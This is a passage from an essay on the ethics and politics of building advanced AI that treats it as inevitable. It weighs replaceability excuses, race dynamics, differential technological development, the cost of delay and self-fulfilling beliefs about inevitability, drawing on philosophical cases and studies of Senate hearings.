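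The leading researchers seem especially hard to replace. According to Drago, Meta offered one of them a billion dollars, and when the researcher refused, it reportedly had to add another 500 million. No company would pay that much for someone it could easily replace. Most engineers never get such offers, so they can more plausibly say they are replaceable, and this will become more plausible if AI takes over more of their work.

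A very small contribution isn't necessarily zero. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal the lunch of one of 100 villagers. A week later they feel guilty, so each instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of 100. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, and that share is still one lunch. By the same reasoning, if 1,000 engineers together brought a dangerous AI system forward by a year, each would be responsible for nearly nine hours of it.

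Glover applies this only to harm that grows by degrees. In an election, a single vote either changes the winner or doesn't. AI capabilities mostly improve by degrees, so an engineer's work is more like taking beans than casting a vote. But if a company would have reached a decisive advantage first anyway, one more engineer might not affect who wins.

### Would a careless builder take over?

Companies can use a stronger version of the excuse by saying that their substitutes would be worse. Politicians have often defended arms sales to brutal governments in a similar way. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* discusses the "inconsequence argument", that a sale can be permissible if it leaves the victims no worse off than they would have been without it. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines an argument by British politicians that arming Saudi Arabia can be laudable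 as well as permissible.

Christensen replies that the inconsequence argument often fails even if another country would have sold the same weapons. A sale can also harm the victims through what it expresses about them, and a second country's sale would add to that harm instead of replacing it.

An AI company might say that if it closed, less careful companies would lead the field. This could be a good reason to stay. Suppose a careless company working alone has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If a careful rival whose own AI would have only a 10% chance enters the race and wins half the time, the overall chance of disaster falls to 20%.

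But entering the race may also change how the other company behaves. If the extra competition made both companies cut corners, and so raised the danger from each by more than 10 percentage points, the careful company would have made the world less safe. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a fourth team raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 50% when *μ* = 2, enmity is at its highest and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams in that version are equally careful, so it leaves out the benefit of a careful winner, but it shows that another competitor can greatly increase the danger.

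Every company can believe it is more careful than its rivals, but they can't all be right. A company that gives this reason for building advanced AI should therefore say what it does more safely than others, let outsiders check, and say what would persuade it to stop.

### Betty and the goat

A person may still be responsible for an act even if a substitute would have done exactly the same thing at the same time. *Transfer Principles and Moral Responsibility* (Stump and Fischer, 2000) retells a case by the philosopher Mark Ravizza in which Betty sets off explosives to start an avalanche that will destroy an enemy camp. Unknown to her, a goat has kicked loose a boulder, which starts another avalanche. Either avalanche alone would destroy the camp, and both contribute to its destruction.

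Ravizza used the case against a rule like van Inwagen's Beta, but about responsibility instead of choice. The rule says that if nobody is responsible for *p* or for the fact that *p* leads to *q*, then nobody is responsible for *q*. Nobody is responsible for the goat kicking the boulder, or for the fact that if it does, the camp will be destroyed. But Betty is at least partly responsible for the destruction, since she caused it freely and on purpose.

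Ted Warfield tried to save the rule by requiring *p* to make *q* logically necessary. The goat's kick doesn't do that, because the boulder might have stopped halfway. Stump and Fischer answer with a version in which the laws of nature and the state of the mountain just beforehand guarantee the avalanche, while Betty's earlier decision remains free. They think nobody is responsible for those laws and conditions, but that Betty is still partly responsible for the avalanche. Stump is less sure than Fischer that Ravizza's case defeats the original argument, because the rule may fail only when two causes operate at once.

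Unlike the goat, an engineer's substitute usually never does the work. This makes the engineer's responsibility clearer, because it is as if only one avalanche fell. There is also a practical reason to reject the excuse. If "someone else would have done it" excused one company, it would excuse all its rivals too, and the threat of a lawsuit would deter none of them.

The choice that keeps a person free of blame may still not be the best one. If Betty had stayed at home, she would have been innocent, but the goat's avalanche would have destroyed the camp anyway. Glover discusses the view that a person should refuse to take part in wrongdoing even if it will go ahead without them. He calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but doesn't think they always choose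 rightly. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives but will free 19 if a visitor shoots one. Glover thinks that if the visitor refuses in order to stay innocent, other people suffer for it.

A safety researcher who could prevent a serious accident may have good reason to work at an AI company whose main project is objectionable. But the researcher needs evidence that they could prevent one, and it isn't enough to think that somebody else would otherwise take the job.

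### What remains open if the arrival is fixed

Even if nobody can prevent advanced AI, people may be able to influence when it arrives, what else exists by then, and who controls it. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence was unavoidable but hoped people could choose good initial conditions for it.

Suppose that a dangerous kind of AI will arrive in five years, and a reliable way to control it in seven. For two years, the world would have the AI without a reliable way to control it. Researchers could close that gap by finding the method two years sooner, or governments could close it by delaying the AI for two years, though the AI would still arrive in either case.

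Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. Drago, who supports it, gives the example of the Apollo programme, in which the US government developed the technology to reach the Moon long before there was a market for it. Drago says the programme also gave the makers of integrated circuits a stable early market. Apollo is good evidence that a government can speed up a technology, but not that it can slow one down. That may not matter much, because a protective technology can arrive first without anyone slowing the dangerous one.

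For AI, Drago wants companies to build tools that make workers more productive before others build systems that replace them. Workers who fear for their jobs should be eager customers. But if automation comes first, many will have lost the wages they would have spent on the tools, and the market could disappear just when people need the tools most. This is a good reason to start early, but it is also a weakness in the plan. Barnett and colleagues would add that machines that need no worker will eventually outcompete such tools. Even if they are right, the tools could give people more years to save money and change the law.

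Another objection is that people often can't tell which technologies are protective. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Better methods for making AI follow instructions reduce accidents, but they also make AI more useful, which attracts customers and investment. Competitors may also refuse to wait for the protective technology, and governments can fund the wrong research.

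Drago admits that this kind of steering is hard and needs a lot of money and a clear view of the danger. The objections apply most strongly to detailed plans for all technology, and less to modest measures that would be useful in many futures, such as repairing old software or testing new ways to shut AI systems down. Drago also observes that Mechanize is steering too, because it has chosen to speed up full automation before anyone has built competitive tools for workers.

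### The price of waiting

If advanced AI is coming anyway, delay also postpones its benefits. Barnett and colleagues think that automating all work would produce cures that greatly lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps end chronic pain. Amodei has guessed that powerful AI could make at least 50 years of progress in biology within a decade. *The Compulsory Imaginary* objects that Amodei's figures rest on speculative assumptions rather than a model. Amodei also lists factors that would slow progress, including the speed of the physical world and constraints from humans. For example, a drug trial may have to follow patients for years, even if AI designed the drug quickly.

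Delaying advanced AI could still lead to a huge number of deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would soon prevent a third of those deaths, a five-year delay would lead to 100 million more deaths, roughly 1.25% of the world's population. If the delay lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than 1.25 percentage points, it would save more lives on average than it lost.

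| Length of delay | Lives lost while waiting | Reduction in danger needed to make up for them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 million | 0.25 points |
| 5 years | 100 million | 1.25 points |
| 20 years | 400 million | 5 points |

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that AI would prevent a third of deaths, and on how people value different lives. Anyone who also cares about future generations will accept a longer delay to avoid extinction. Someone who thinks a delay would hardly reduce the danger should want a shorter one, or none. A delay does little good if nobody uses the time to make AI safer. It could even increase the danger if chips kept improving while companies stopped training new models, because the first model after the pause might then be far more capable than the last one before it.

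Governments may be able to prevent some of the harm from delaying AI by delaying only the most dangerous systems. Researchers could still use existing AI to look for drugs, and hospitals could still adopt any the researchers found. How much harm this would prevent depends on whether finding the best cures requires superintelligence, which nobody knows.

### When belief makes it true

Believing that AI is inevitable may make it more likely, as Fisher and Severini warned. In the assurance game with a 50% danger, a government that sees a 70% chance of its rival stopping expects 5.2 points from stopping and 4.4 from racing, so it stops. If its advisers persuade it that AI is inevitable and that its rival has only a 20% chance of stopping, it expects 2.2 points from stopping and 3.4 from racing, so it races, even though the danger and the rewards haven't changed.

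Belief in replaceability can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose ten scientists could do a dangerous job, and each would refuse if that would stop the work. If each expects the other nine to accept, all ten will be willing. The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is then true for each of them only because the others believe it too.

Some evidence suggests that people think like this. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) asked people to judge craftspeople who had helped build a ship, which needed a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. In three experiments, people held a helper less responsible when a substitute would have been easier to find. So in a village with four carpenters but only two tailors, the tailor who helped would get more credit than the carpenter. These were judgements about successes, so they don't show that people excuse harm to the same extent.

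Wu and Gerstenberg also describe an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which participants could accept money in return for the death of a mouse. More accepted when trading in a market than when deciding alone. One explanation is that traders could tell themselves somebody else would make the deal, but a market differs from a private decision in other ways too. This experiment is closer to the choice an AI engineer faces because the participants had to act.

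Most of the evidence about AI itself concerns what people say. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach studied about 15 hours of testimony from all six of the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped short passages by theme. The recurring ideas were that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must develop it to protect American values. Leach counts ten of 16 participants as industry representatives, although elsewhere she gives the number of witnesses as 21.

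Leach writes that the logic of inevitability had a "direct impact" on how senators saw their role. Her main example is Senator Richard Blumenthal, who doubted that a pause would happen and compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers. The hearings show that senators and executives used similar language, but not that the executives persuaded the senators. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, and Nvidia's William Dally used the same image only at the third. Blumenthal may also have doubted a pause because he knew how his colleagues would vote. To show that the executives influenced the senators, a researcher would need to know what the senators thought before the hearings, and ideally compare them with similar politicians who heard different testimony.

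In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett closely reads two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's much longer *Machines of Loving Grace*. He finds that each author distances himself from hype before making sweeping predictions, presents AGI as the next stage of history, mentions risks without letting them change the conclusion, and makes companies like his own seem necessary without discussing their commercial interests.

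Barkett's reading is persuasive in places. For example, when Altman sums up years of research as "deep learning worked", he leaves out the investors and rival ideas. But some of the quotations fit less well. Altman says that "human will" helps pave the way to the new age, which implies that people could withhold it. And when Amodei writes "if not inevitably", he is describing how humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law. Barkett acknowledges that his method can't show whether readers were persuaded, but he cites research on how promises about a technology attract money, staff and legitimacy, which make the promises more likely to come true.

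Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a similar concern about the word "race" in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, and they suggested describing AI in ways that encourage cooperation. The assurance game shows how this could happen, since a government that constantly hears about a race will expect its rivals to race. But the same language might also frighten people into demanding limits, so a warning that superintelligence is coming could lead one official to fund it and another to draft a ban.

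Researchers could test part of this by telling one randomly chosen group that advanced AI is inevitable and another that it depends on political decisions, then asking both whether they would support a treaty, apply for a job at an AI company or give money to a safety group. If the first group were less willing to support a treaty, that would be much better evidence than speeches, especially if the participants were officials or engineers who make such choices at work.
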